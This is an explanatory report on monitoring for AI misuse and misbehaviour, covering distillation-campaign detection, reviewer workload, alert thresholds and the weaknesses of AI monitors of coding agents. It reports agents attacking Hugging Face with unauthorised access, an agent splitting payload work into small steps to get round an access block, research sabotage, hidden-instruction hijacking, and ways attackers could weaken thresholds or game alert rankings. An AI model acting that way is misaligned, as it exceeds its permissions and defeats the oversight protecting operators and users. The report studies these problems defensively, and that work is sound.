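The 50 planted accounts made up 14% to 50% of the monitored population in the main tests, a far larger share than is likely on a large service. In a population of 100,000, they would make up 0.05%. When they were 2.5% of the population or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near 1%. Some detectors still ranked campaigns above harmless groups in larger populations, but only when thresholds were chosen from the test data itself, which an operator could not do in practice.

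The test also covers few weeks and one kind of traffic. Even if 24 independent weeks produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be about 12%. WildChat contains consumer conversations, whereas businesses that connect their own software to a model probably run more scripts and tests. An internet address is a poor substitute for an account, since an office may share one address and a traveller may use several. When Khilar made campaigns resemble ordinary use more closely, two of the three detectors caught none in the untouched weeks, while the third, hollowed selection, caught 50% to 96%. An attacker who can influence the traffic used to set the threshold can weaken all three.

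### What can separate look-alikes

The α/π bound holds only while the monitor has no information that distinguishes a campaign from its look-alike. A calendar of public events, such as elections, holidays and examination dates, can help with groups that react to them. It would have accounted for two of the ten days that Vargas and colleagues examined, the State of the Union address and Remembrance Sunday. For an unscheduled event, such as the emergency declaration, reviewers would have to check the news. But an attacker can act on the same dates, so a coinciding event makes an innocent explanation more likely without proving it.

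Links between accounts are often more informative than the similarity of their requests. A company that tests a model from ten accounts usually pays for them openly, while someone using fraudulent accounts has to hide the connection, so matching requests are somewhat more suspicious when the accounts have no visible link. But students with the same homework also send matching requests from accounts with no visible link, so this pattern alone does not show bad intent.

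Links also help investigators map a group once they know part of it. Khilar assumed that investigators knew the size of a campaign and had already identified 30% of its accounts from other evidence. Adding the accounts that behaved most like the known ones then recovered 96% to 100% of the whole group.

Khilar also simulated an active test, in which the provider slows down the flagged accounts at random times and checks whether their work moves to other accounts. Because the times are random, ordinary changes in traffic cannot explain why work consistently moves when the accounts slow down. The test gave good evidence that accounts were working together but little evidence of why. It caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged 82% to 98% of harmless teams that shared a queue of tasks and moved work in the same way.

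The organisation can also ask what the activity is for. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) describes an anonymous forum post from November 2026 by someone whose firm Anthropic had reportedly accused of distillation and given 24 hours to prove its innocence. The writer said the firm trained no models and suspected that automated tests, which ran whenever it changed its AI settings, had caused the alert. The story is unconfirmed, because the writer did not publish Anthropic's message and Anthropic had not commented publicly two days later. It is consistent with how Khilar's detectors responded to harmless benchmark runs.

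KIberblick recommends that firms use separate access keys for live services, tests and benchmarks, and keep logs of what started each batch of requests. The code for a test and its dated history of changes can also support an explanation. These records are better evidence than a stated purpose, which anyone can invent. They can also reveal that an intruder used stolen keys, whose activity would otherwise look like the customer's.

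A failure to answer is weak evidence of an attack when harmless groups greatly outnumber attackers. Suppose there are 1,000 harmless look-alikes for each attacker, 90% of the harmless groups can produce convincing records within a day, and an attacker can fake them 10% of the time. On average, 100 harmless groups and 0.9 attackers will fail, so only about one in 112 of those who fail is an attacker. An organisation that closes every account without a good answer would mostly punish harmless people who keep poor records or miss a message.

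### The cost to innocent groups and to privacy

Harmless coordination repeatedly triggers alerts on the same groups, while chance false alerts tend to fall on different people each week. A firm that ran a maths benchmark from ten accounts every week would trigger about nine alarms in ten weeks at the two-scale test's detection rate. The organisation could approve the firm after one review and then ignore similar activity. But anyone who stole the firm's keys would inherit that approval, so it should cover only a specific kind of activity and expire after a set time.

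One alarm about a group can also affect many people. Khilar estimated that multi-outlier selection would flag about 160 harmless accounts a week in a population of 100,000. Reviewing them would take up most of the running example's review capacity, even though 100,000 is only a tenth of its population. In the simulated test that slowed accounts down, between 16 and 42 legitimate accounts would be harmed for each detection, and the test took twelve weeks. Vargas and colleagues warned that treating all coordination as either guilty or innocent could lead a platform to suspend legitimate users. On a political platform, those users may be activists who were only organising.

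Providers may still judge some of these drawbacks acceptable. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new measures cut the data that distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) lists banning tens of thousands of accounts and blocking attempts to extract the model's reasoning among the measures. The blocking software has a false positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to requests, up to 10,000 of every ten million harmless requests could be blocked. Since September 2026, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests when the safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1%, so some customers pay for the provider's mistakes. Refunding confirmed errors would reduce this cost without weakening the block.

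Pooled monitoring also affects the privacy of people it never flags. Khilar warns that combining all users' requests into one statistic can create side channels, which are indirect ways to learn private information from how a system behaves. Flagged groups lose more privacy, because reviewers may need to read their messages, see who pays for their accounts or find out who works with whom. The information that best distinguishes a plan from harmless coordination is often more private than the records that caused the alert.

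Khilar recommends human review before any penalty, under rules for how the organisation may use pooled data. Asking the group for an explanation can be less intrusive than searching its records, and it lets an innocent group choose what to disclose. However, it also warns a guilty group. If the suspected harm is slow, such as copying a model, the organisation can usually ask first and leave the accounts open for a few days. If people could be hurt within days, it may have to examine private records before it contacts anyone.

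## How many alerts reviewers can handle

Finding out whether a flagged actor or group has an innocent explanation takes reviewers' time. An organisation can estimate how many reviewers it needs from three numbers:

reviewers needed = alerts a week × hours per alert / review hours per reviewer a week

Suppose a review in the running example takes half an hour on average, and each reviewer has 25 hours a week for reviews after meetings, training and writing up cases. Reviewing 200 alerts then takes 100 hours, a week's work for four reviewers. The detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% raises about 1,000 alerts a week, which would take 20 reviewers.

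If the four reviewers work through alerts in order of arrival, the backlog grows by 800 a week. After ten weeks it contains 8,000 alerts, and a new one will wait 40 weeks. The reviewers therefore have to leave most alerts unread. If they pick 200 at random each week, they will open 18% of dangerous cases. If they pick the 200 with the highest scores, they will open about 80%, assuming the scores follow bell curves.

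A few long investigations can also use up much of the week. If two of the 200 alerts need 20 hours each, the total rises from 100 hours to 139. Some cases take far longer. Semafor describes an inquiry by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into OpenAI agents that attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and found about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs, many of them millions of tokens long. A token is a word or part of one, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read. In six eight-hour days, three people could read fewer than three transcripts of that length in full, so they need software to find the passages that matter.

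### Why delay rises near full load

A queue forms even when reviewers can handle the average number of alerts, because alerts arrive unevenly and some reviews take longer than others. In the simplest model, the team is a single reviewer, alerts arrive at random, and most reviews are short but a few are long.

If A alerts arrive a week and the team can review C, the load is u = A / C. Let P(n) be the share of time when n alerts are waiting or under review. In the long run, the number of alerts rises from n to n + 1 as often as it falls back, so A × P(n) = C × P(n + 1). Each probability is therefore u times the one before, which makes the average number of alerts u / (1 − u). One alert is under review for a share u of the time, and subtracting it leaves the queue:

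average number waiting = u / (1 − u) − u = u² / (1 − u)

The average wait is this number divided by the number of alerts that arrive per hour. The table applies the formula to a team that can review 200 alerts in a 40-hour week.

| Load | Alerts a week | Average number waiting | Average wait in working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 0.5 | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 160 | 3.2 | 48 minutes |
| 90% | 180 | 8.1 | 1.8 hours |
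| 95% | 190 | 18 | 3.8 hours |
| 99% | 198 | 98 | 20 hours |

Going from 80% to 95% of the team's capacity takes only 30 more alerts a week, but the average wait becomes almost five times as long. At 100%, the average wait keeps growing, because the team has no spare time to make up for periods when it had nothing to review.

Pooled monitoring probably produces longer queues than this, because harmless groups tend to set off many alerts at once. If alerts arrive in batches of ten at a load of 80%, about 21 wait on average instead of 3.2.

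Reviewers can shorten the wait for urgent alerts by reading them first. At a load of 95%, if the tenth of alerts scored most serious go to the front of the queue, those alerts wait about 13 minutes on average. The rest wait 4.2 hours instead of 3.8, a small added delay that is worthwhile if the score correctly identifies the urgent cases.

### What reviewers miss when true cases are rare

Even with enough time, a reviewer may fail to recognise a dangerous case. If the 200 highest-scoring alerts include 80% of dangerous cases, each of the four reviewers sees a dangerous case about once every five weeks, among 250 alerts. Psychologists have found that people miss targets more often when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect.

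In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues used artificial images of baggage to show that people miss more targets when targets are rare. The miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that later experiments raised miss rates from 10% to 30% or 40% by changing only how often targets appeared.

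Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 scans in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because a false alarm in the session could not affect any patient's care.

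*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, unlike some other studies, found no rise in misses when lesions were rare, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

Caruso and colleagues explain that when targets are rare, people mostly see just as well but demand more evidence before they report one. Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of dangerous cases and wrongly escalates 10% of harmless ones. If the reviewer becomes stricter and misses 35% of dangerous cases instead of 10%, wrong escalations fall to about 1.5% under the bell-curve model. That could be a sensible trade if each escalation takes days of work. Inattention has no such benefit, and it accounted for most misses in an experiment with 60 people, according to *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026).

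Feedback seems to make people stricter about what counts as a target when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments with road hazards and blood cells in which this happened only when people learned whether their answers were right. Without feedback, people who classify items one at a time sometimes expand a rare category to include examples they would once have rejected. Reviewers of alerts usually learn what happened to the cases they escalated but not to those they closed, so it is hard to predict whether they will become stricter or more lenient.

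The effect is difficult to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group, including having two people search together and making searchers answer more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards could reduce the effect. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting known cases improved sensitivity no more than having two people read every scan did.

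Planted cases would still displace few real ones in the running example. If 20 invented dangerous cases replaced the 20 lowest-ranked of the 200 weekly alerts, the share of real dangerous cases that reviewers open would fall only from 80% to 79%. The planted cases would make up for that loss if they cut the reviewers' miss rate from 30% to 29%. They would also provide about 1,000 tests a year of how often reviewers miss dangerous cases, as long as the reviewers cannot tell that they are invented.

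These experiments are only a rough guide to alert review. In the 62 comparisons that Caruso and colleagues collected, targets counted as rare when they appeared in 1% to 30% of trials. Only about 0.4% of the 200 highest-scoring alerts would be true, and reviewers spend half an hour on each alert, whereas participants in the experiments glanced at an image.

### When it is reasonable to dismiss an alert

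Hospital software warns doctors when they prescribe two drugs that may interact, and doctors override up to 90% of these warnings. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* links the overrides to alert fatigue, frequent false positives, warnings with little clinical relevance and poor visual design.

*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 interaction warnings at a Saudi hospital in 2020. Doctors overrode 92% of them. But in about 60% of the overrides, the doctor kept the prescription and said they would follow the warning's advice, either by monitoring the patient (a third of overrides) or by adjusting the dose (27%).

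The override rate does not show how many overrides were appropriate. A busy doctor may choose whichever override reason closes the alert fastest. To judge an override, someone has to examine the patient's condition at the time and check whether the promised monitoring took place.

Doctors overrode a more selective warning much less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Between 2020 and 2024, doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 of these warnings, or 37%.

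| Warnings | Share overridden |
|---|---|
| Patient had taken such a painkiller before | 60% |
| Patient had not | 4% |
| Patient breaks the drug down very slowly | 30% |
| Patient breaks it down somewhat slowly | 39% |

Tiredness alone would not explain such a large gap between patients who had taken the painkillers before and those who had not. The yearly override rate also stayed between 34% and 40% and did not rise steadily as doctors saw more warnings. Doctors probably reasoned that a patient who had already tolerated the drug could take it again. This is reasonable, although a drug that caused no trouble at first can cause harm later.

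*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* uses patients' tolerance of earlier doses to identify false allergy warnings. A pooled monitor could similarly rank an activity lower if the actor had done it harmlessly for years, although an attacker can also build up a harmless history.

An organisation can plant alerts of known strength at random times to test whether reviewers dismiss alerts because they are tired or because the evidence is weak. If reviewers dismiss weak alerts but catch strong ones throughout the day, they are responding to the evidence, and only better alerts will change their behaviour. If they catch fewer alerts of the same strength late in a shift, shorter shifts may help. EMA's years of reviews suggest that reviewers need not become careless when few alerts turn out to be real.

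### What an AI developer's alert counts can show

The monitor for coding agents that OpenAI described in March 2026 checked tens of millions of runs, and no real run reached the highest severity level. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that the monitor is an AI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reads each session within 30 minutes of its end. It sees the agent's actions and written reasoning, and sends suspicious sessions to people. In five months it raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by employees deliberately testing the system.

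That is about 45 moderate alerts a week. At half an hour each, one person could review them, though some surely took longer. If there were 20 million runs, the monitor rated about one in 20,000 as moderate. The published figures do not include how many alerts were correct, so we cannot calculate the monitor's precision.

They also cannot show how many harmful runs the monitor missed. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure misses in real traffic. Its monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately, but GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that this is weak evidence that the monitor misses little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose there were 100 obvious cases and 900 subtle ones. A monitor that caught all the obvious cases and a tenth of the subtle ones would flag every case employees reported but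 miss 81% of the total.

One flagged agent got an "Access is denied" error and looked for ways around it. It split the work of building a payload into small steps so that none looked obviously problematic, then gave up and complied with the restriction. The monitor could connect the steps because it read the full conversation.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, recommends that companies report results for the whole detection process. A company can insert test attacks and count how many reach a human reviewer and how many of those the reviewer escalates. If the monitor flags 90% of attacks, a later filter keeps 80% of those and reviewers recognise 70% of what remains, the process catches about 50% of attacks. Publishing only the monitor's 90% would make the process look much safer than it is.

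Reviewers' workload can change quickly. On 16 September, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues. Later that month, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour (cited in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). At half an hour each, 20,000 episodes would take 10,000 hours, or eight years for one reviewer in the running example.

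The March figures cover earlier models and only internal coding work, so these events do not contradict them. The Hugging Face attack came from agents taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says that an internal team noticed some of the agents' unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, and that early signals should have led to a quicker response. Catching the attack earlier therefore depended on how people handled warning signs as well as on whether anyone saw them.

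### Automated first review

Organisations can use software to clear most false alerts before a person sees them. Suppose a first check in the running example flags 1% of harmless cases, or 10,000 a week, and a second check has the same false alarm rate. If their errors are independent, both checks will flag only 100 harmless cases a week, or 0.01% of them. That is half the number reviewers can examine.

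But the errors may overlap, as they could in Senator's example of two tests. If half of the first check's false alerts also deceive the second, about 5,000 harmless cases pass both, or 0.5% of the total. Reviewers would then receive 25 times as many alerts as they can handle. The rate that matters is how often the second check is wrong about cases that have already fooled the first:

combined false positive rate = first check's false positive rate × share of its false alerts that pass the second

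To stay within 200 alerts a week, the second check has to clear at least 98% of the first check's false alerts. The organisation should therefore test it on those alerts. A test on ordinary traffic would give a reassuring 1% in both of the situations above.

The checks are more likely to make different mistakes if they use different evidence. A second model that reads the same transcript may wrongly flag the same coincidence. A model that can also look up whether a firm had scheduled a test is more likely to clear a harmless group.

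Each extra check also discards some dangerous cases. If each of two checks catches 90% of them and their misses are independent, together they catch 81%. An organisation could set the first check to flag more cases and use the second to remove the false alarms, but this uses more computing.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer sequence. It starts with activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal signals, followed by a model that acts as reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and then a response by people. Running the checks that need the least computing first saves a lot of it. If a thorough check uses 100 times as much computing per case as a quick one but examines only 1% of cases, the two use the same amount in total. The total can still be large. By OpenAI's figure, its new monitoring adds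 about 20% to computing, as Constantin (2026) reported that August in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

### Ranking alerts by the value of a review

The alert most likely to be true is not always the best one to read next. A review is worth little if nobody can act on the result, and an hour spent on one difficult case might have been enough for several easy ones. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose a score for choosing which AI-written answers people should check:

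review value = risk of error × how readily a reviewer could fix it × severity / cost of review

The researchers tested it on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. They had planted errors in half of the answers, and there was time to review 144. Even a perfect ranking would therefore leave 60% of the 360 answers with errors unreviewed.

| Result after 144 reviews | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value |
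|---|---|---|
| Errors left unreviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Errors left uncorrected | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Unreviewed errors, weighted by severity | 55% | 67% |

Both rankings found almost as many errors as possible, but ranking by review value led to about 102 corrections instead of 43. It did this by favouring easy repairs, such as wrong numbers that a reviewer could replace from a table. It left every overstated claim unreviewed, along with more of the severe errors than the other ranking did. An organisation looking for dangerous plans would not want that trade-off, because one severe case may matter more than thousands of minor ones.

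The experiment had no human reviewers. The researchers scored each type of error by how easy it was to fix and used fixed rules to decide which corrections succeeded. When they raised the inputs to those scores by 0.2, ranking by review value corrected slightly fewer errors than ranking by risk.

Applying the same idea to pooled monitoring requires a severity scale based on the harm a plan could do. The table compares three invented alerts. An alert's value is the probability of danger times the chance that a review would prevent the harm times the size of the harm, divided by the hours the review takes.

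| Alert | Probability of danger | Chance that review prevents harm | Harm | Hours | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small payment fraud | 5% | 80% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Attack that is almost complete | 2% | 10% | 100 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Attack in its early stages | 1% | 80% | 100 | 0.5 | 1.60 |

Ranking by risk puts the payment fraud first and the early attack last. Ranking by value reverses the order, because reviewers can still stop the early attack and it could do far more harm than the fraud. The value ranking depends on guesses about harm and preventability, and errors in those guesses multiply together. An attacker who learns the formula could also make a case slow to review so that it drops down the list. Reserving some reviews for the highest-risk alerts, however long they take to investigate, would make that harder.

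## How to set the alert threshold

The alert threshold determines how many cases reviewers see and how many dangerous cases they miss. An organisation can choose the threshold that minimises expected loss, cap the false positive rate, send reviewers as many cases as they can handle, or require a minimum precision. The table shows the result of each rule in the running example, using the bell-curve detector (d′ = 3.61).

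| Rule | Setting | Alert threshold | False alerts a week | Dangerous cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected cost | A miss costs as much as 100,000 false alerts | 2.44 | 7,300 | 88% |
| Cap the false positive rate | At most 0.1% | 3.09 | 1,000 | 70% |
| Fill review capacity | 200 alerts a week | 3.54 | 200 | 53% |
| Require a minimum precision | At least 1% | 3.97 | 35 | 36% |
| Require a minimum precision | At least 10% | 4.71 | 1.2 | 13% |

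### Minimising expected cost

Let p be the probability that a case is dangerous, given its score. If the organisation stays silent, its expected loss is p times the cost of a miss. If it raises an alert, its expected loss is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alert. Raising an alert is therefore cheaper when:

p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alert / cost of a miss

The left side is the posterior odds, which equal the prior odds, b / (1 − b), times the likelihood ratio. Dividing both sides by the prior odds gives the rule:

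likelihood ratio > ((1 − b) / b) × (cost of a false alert / cost of a miss)

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) traces this rule to work on signal detection published in 1954. In the running example, (1 − b) / b is about a million.

| A miss costs as much as | Likelihood ratio needed | False alerts a week | Dangerous cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
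| 1 false alert | 1 million | 0.009 | 2% |
| 1,000 false alerts | 1,000 | 100 | 46% |
| 100,000 false alerts | 10 | 7,300 | 88% |
| 10 million false alerts | 0.1 | 122,000 | 99% |

The threshold in the first row minimises the total number of mistakes, and so maximises accuracy. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, surveyed papers from three machine-learning conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. Here, an organisation that chose its threshold to maximise accuracy would miss 98% of dangerous cases.

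In the last row, the organisation flags cases even when the evidence is up to ten times more probable for a harmless case than for a dangerous one. At this threshold, the bell-curve detector flags 12% of harmless cases, and a weaker detector with a d′ of 1 flags 96%.

The weight given to a miss should include only the harm that a review would have prevented. If reviewers recognise 70% of the dangerous cases they see, but half of those reach them too late to stop, a review prevents only 35% of the harm. If the full harm of a miss is as bad as 100,000 false alerts, counting only the preventable part raises the required likelihood ratio from 10 to 29 and reduces false alerts from 7,300 a week to about 3,100.

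The rule also requires a new threshold whenever the base rate changes. Swets and colleagues describe HIV tests whose manufacturers chose thresholds for screening donated blood. The thresholds stayed the same when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people. Estimated infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If a miss and a false alarm were equally harmful, the best likelihood ratio cut-off would be over 3,000 for the donors and about 1 for the clinic visitors.

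### Capping the false positive rate

The Neyman–Pearson rule is to set a maximum acceptable false positive rate and find as many dangerous cases as possible without exceeding it. The best way to do this is to flag the cases with the highest likelihood ratios. Suppose two patterns each appear in one harmless case in 10,000, but one appears in 10% of dangerous cases and the other in 1%. Flagging either pattern adds the same amount to the false positive rate, but flagging the first finds ten times as many dangerous cases.

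This rule needs neither a base rate nor a cost estimate. Scurich, John and Burns (2022) point out this advantage in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, a study of how to choose low-risk air passengers for faster screening. But every cap implies a cost ratio. In the running example, a cap of 0.1% is the best choice only if a miss costs about as much as 10,000 false alerts. If that ratio seems far too low, the organisation should raise the cap.

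The organisation also has to estimate the false positive rate from a sample. If it sets the threshold at the score that exactly 0.02% of sampled harmless cases exceed, the true rate will be above 0.02% about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) warn in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* that the true rate can be much higher than the cap. Their method sets a stricter threshold that keeps the true rate within the cap with a chosen level of confidence.

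*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) gives the smallest number of harmless cases this method needs:

n = ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Here α is the cap and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. With δ at 5%, a cap of 5% requires 59 independent harmless cases and a cap of 0.02% requires about 15,000, which is consistent with the rule of three. With only that many cases, the threshold has to be at the highest score in the sample. With a million cases and a cap of 0.02%, the threshold can be low enough to flag about 175 of them, rather than the 200 that the cap appears to allow.

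### Filling the review capacity

The organisation can instead review the 200 highest-scoring cases each week. That means a false positive rate of 0.02% and a threshold of 3.54. The share of dangerous cases found then depends on how well the detector separates dangerous cases from harmless ones.

| d′ | Dangerous cases found with 200 reviews a week |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 4 | 68% |
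| 5 | 93% |

Scurich and colleagues list published d′ values of about 1.0 for tornado forecasts, 2.0 for a blood test for prostate cancer and 1.5 to 2.7 for lie detectors. They note that values of 3 or more are rare. A pooled monitor no better than these tests would miss most dangerous cases at this threshold.

Changing the alert threshold cannot fix a weak detector. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) asked people how likely it was that someone had sabotaged a research assignment, and no threshold combined high sensitivity with few false alarms. At a threshold of 30%, they caught 45 of 55 sabotaged assignments but also flagged 36 of 49 harmless ones. At 70%, they caught 12 of the sabotaged assignments and still flagged 10 of the harmless ones.

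With a weekly quota, only the order of the scores matters, so the detector can overstate every probability tenfold without changing which cases reviewers see. Flores and colleagues distinguish such quotas, which hospitals also face when allocating intensive-care beds, from decisions an organisation can make about each case separately.

A quota gives reviewers the same number of alerts in quiet and busy weeks. If a harmless group takes 150 of the 200 places one week, the other 50 allow a false positive rate of only about 0.005%, and the bell-curve detector finds 39% of dangerous cases instead of 53%. Merging the group into one alert would free nearly all of the 150 places. A quota can also delay urgent cases if reviewers wait until the end of the week to see which scores are highest. The organisation can avoid this by using the previous week's cut-off as a provisional threshold.

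### Requiring a minimum precision

For a precision of 1%, the detector's sensitivity divided by its false positive rate (s / f) must be at least about 10,000. The bell-curve detector reaches this at a threshold of 3.97, where it raises about 36 alerts a week and finds 36% of dangerous cases. The reviewers would still have time for 164 more alerts a week, and lowering the threshold to use that time would raise the share found to 53%.

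Requiring a minimum precision before reviewing alerts makes little sense when reviewers have time to spare. The requirement is more useful for decisions that could harm an innocent person, such as closing an account. It may also help if, as Axelsson feared, reviewers ignore alerts that are almost always false.

The least certain alerts can be much less likely to be true than the average alert. At a threshold of 3.97, 1% of all alerts are true, but a case that only just reaches the threshold has about a 1 in 400 chance of being dangerous. To protect each person, the organisation should set a minimum probability of danger for the individual case. Unlike a cap on the false positive rate, this minimum requires an estimate of the base rate.

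### Extreme stakes and finite review

If a miss is as bad as 100,000 false alerts, the organisation should raise about 7,300 alerts a week, but its four reviewers can read only 200. Swets and colleagues describe the same conflict in checks for cracks in aircraft wings. A missed crack can kill many passengers, so there is good reason to flag any doubtful wing. But cracks are so rare that even a fairly strict threshold can ground an unworkable number of sound aircraft.

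A team with limited review capacity could hire more reviewers. The 200th alert in the running example has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being true. If a miss costs 100,000 times as much as a false alert, reviewing one more case like it is worth about 50 times what it costs. The team can use the cost rule to judge whether it is too small, even though its current capacity limits how many alerts it can read this week.

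Returns diminish, however. Going from 200 reviews to 1,000 raises the share of dangerous cases found from 53% to 70%. Finding 88% takes about 146 reviewers, and finding 99% takes about 2,400. Going from 88% to 99% would find one more dangerous case every nine weeks.

If a miss does as much harm as 10 million false alerts, the cost rule justifies even that step. But a large enough estimate of harm can justify flagging anyone, so the estimate needs as much scrutiny as the detector. The calculation also assumes that the 100,000th false alert does no more harm than the first, but investigating an eighth of all actors every week would probably damage trust and privacy in ways that a handful of reviews would not.

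Another option is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Swets and colleagues suggest setting several thresholds, each for a different action. Law schools, for example, often use one score for likely admission and a lower one for likely rejection, and review the applicants in between more closely.

An organisation can set such thresholds by comparing each action with the next milder one. In the table, an unnecessary human review does 1 unit of harm and a successful plan does 100,000.

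| Action | Cost if the case is harmless | Share of harm prevented | Likelihood ratio needed | Harmless cases above this level each week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check of more records | 0.01 | 50% | 0.2 | 87,000 |
| Human review | 1 | 80% | 33 | 2,800 |
| Immediate suspension of the account | 100 | 95% | 6,600 | 11 |

Moving from an automated check to a human review costs 0.99 units more and prevents another 30% of the harm, or 30,000 units. Human review is therefore worthwhile only if the likelihood ratio exceeds about 1,000,000 × 0.99 / 30,000, or 33. Without the automated check, the threshold for human review would be only 12.5. The reviewers still cannot handle 2,800 cases a week, but the automated checks may clear many of them.

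The organisation can also set a separate threshold for each category of harm, based on its severity. Its reviews prevent the most harm when the weakest alert it accepts in each category has the same expected harm. A 1 in 100 chance of a fraud that does 1,000 units of harm has the same expected harm as a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that does 100,000, so reviewers should accept much weaker evidence of attacks than of fraud. But this works only if the monitor can identify which kind of harm a case might lead to, which may be hard early in a plan.

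### Detectors with no strict enough threshold

Some detectors give so many harmless cases their highest score that even the strictest threshold raises too many false alarms. Pramod and colleagues call this minimum false positive rate the saturation floor. If a monitor scores cases from 1 to 10 and gives 2% of harmless ones a 10, any threshold that raises alerts will flag at least 2% of harmless cases.

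Suppose such a monitor also gives 95% of dangerous cases a 10. It would rank a random dangerous case above a random harmless one at least 94% of the time, counting ties as half, which looks excellent. But in the running example, about 20,000 harmless cases a week would also score 10. If reviewers opened 200 of the week's cases with that score at random, they would see just under 1% of the dangerous cases.

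Pramod and colleagues found this problem in several AI monitors. One design had an area under the ROC curve of 0.907 but gave its top score to 15% of harmless runs, so no usable threshold could keep its false alarm rate within their 10% cap. They also tested three main designs on two kinds of attack, using the open model Gemma 4. With a 2% cap, five of the six combinations of design and attack had no usable threshold. The running example needs a false alarm rate a hundred times lower than 2%.

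Scores with few possible values limit the choice of threshold. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged plans split into small steps, a threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless runs. A threshold of 10 flagged no harmless runs in the test but caught only 55% of harmful ones, and no threshold in between was available.

A finer scale can break some ties. Pramod and colleagues averaged five answers from each local model, which allowed scores such as 9.4, but averaging does not help if the model answers 10 every time. Developers can instead use the probability that a model assigns to the word "unsafe". *Iris Content Guard* (2026) builds scores for several conversation monitors from such probabilities.

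Changing what the monitor judges can help more. In some tests, every run contained a hidden malicious instruction. The agent followed it in harmful runs and ignored it in harmless ones. A monitor that judged the whole conversation gave its top score to 63% of harmless runs. A version that judged only the agent's latest action caught 99.7% of harmful runs within the 10% cap.

### Waiting for another signal

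An organisation can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long a computer-security team should wait after an alert before acting. The best policy is hard to use in many situations, so the paper proposes a simpler one that does not plan as far ahead. In simulations, the simpler policy behaved much like the best one and did better than rules that act after a fixed number of alerts.

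The value of waiting depends on how quickly a plan could succeed. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 harmless cases and 0.9 dangerous ones a week, and the organisation suspends every flagged account. If it waits a day, a second signal appears in 5% of the harmless cases and 80% of the dangerous ones still in progress.

| Plans that succeed during the day | Harmless accounts suspended a week | Dangerous cases stopped a week | Wrong suspensions avoided per extra plan missed |
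|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 1,000 | 0.90 | – |
| 2% | 50 | 0.71 | 4,900 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.36 | 1,800 |

If 2% of plans succeed within a day, waiting is better only if a missed plan does less harm than about 4,900 wrong suspensions. If half succeed, the limit falls to about 1,800. Either way, the organisation could still catch some of the missed plans by continuing to watch the accounts that gave no second signal.

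In *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler also study when to stop watching and act. The best policies in their model use thresholds, so the organisation still needs a threshold even if it waits before acting.

Waiting for a second signal is unsafe when the harm is fast or irreversible, or when an attacker can finish without producing one. Pramod and colleagues measured how many messages passed between an agent's first harmful step and the completion of its plan. The median was ten for plans split into small steps, but only two when a hidden instruction had taken control of the agent. A monitor that waited for a second signal would often be too late in hidden-instruction attacks.

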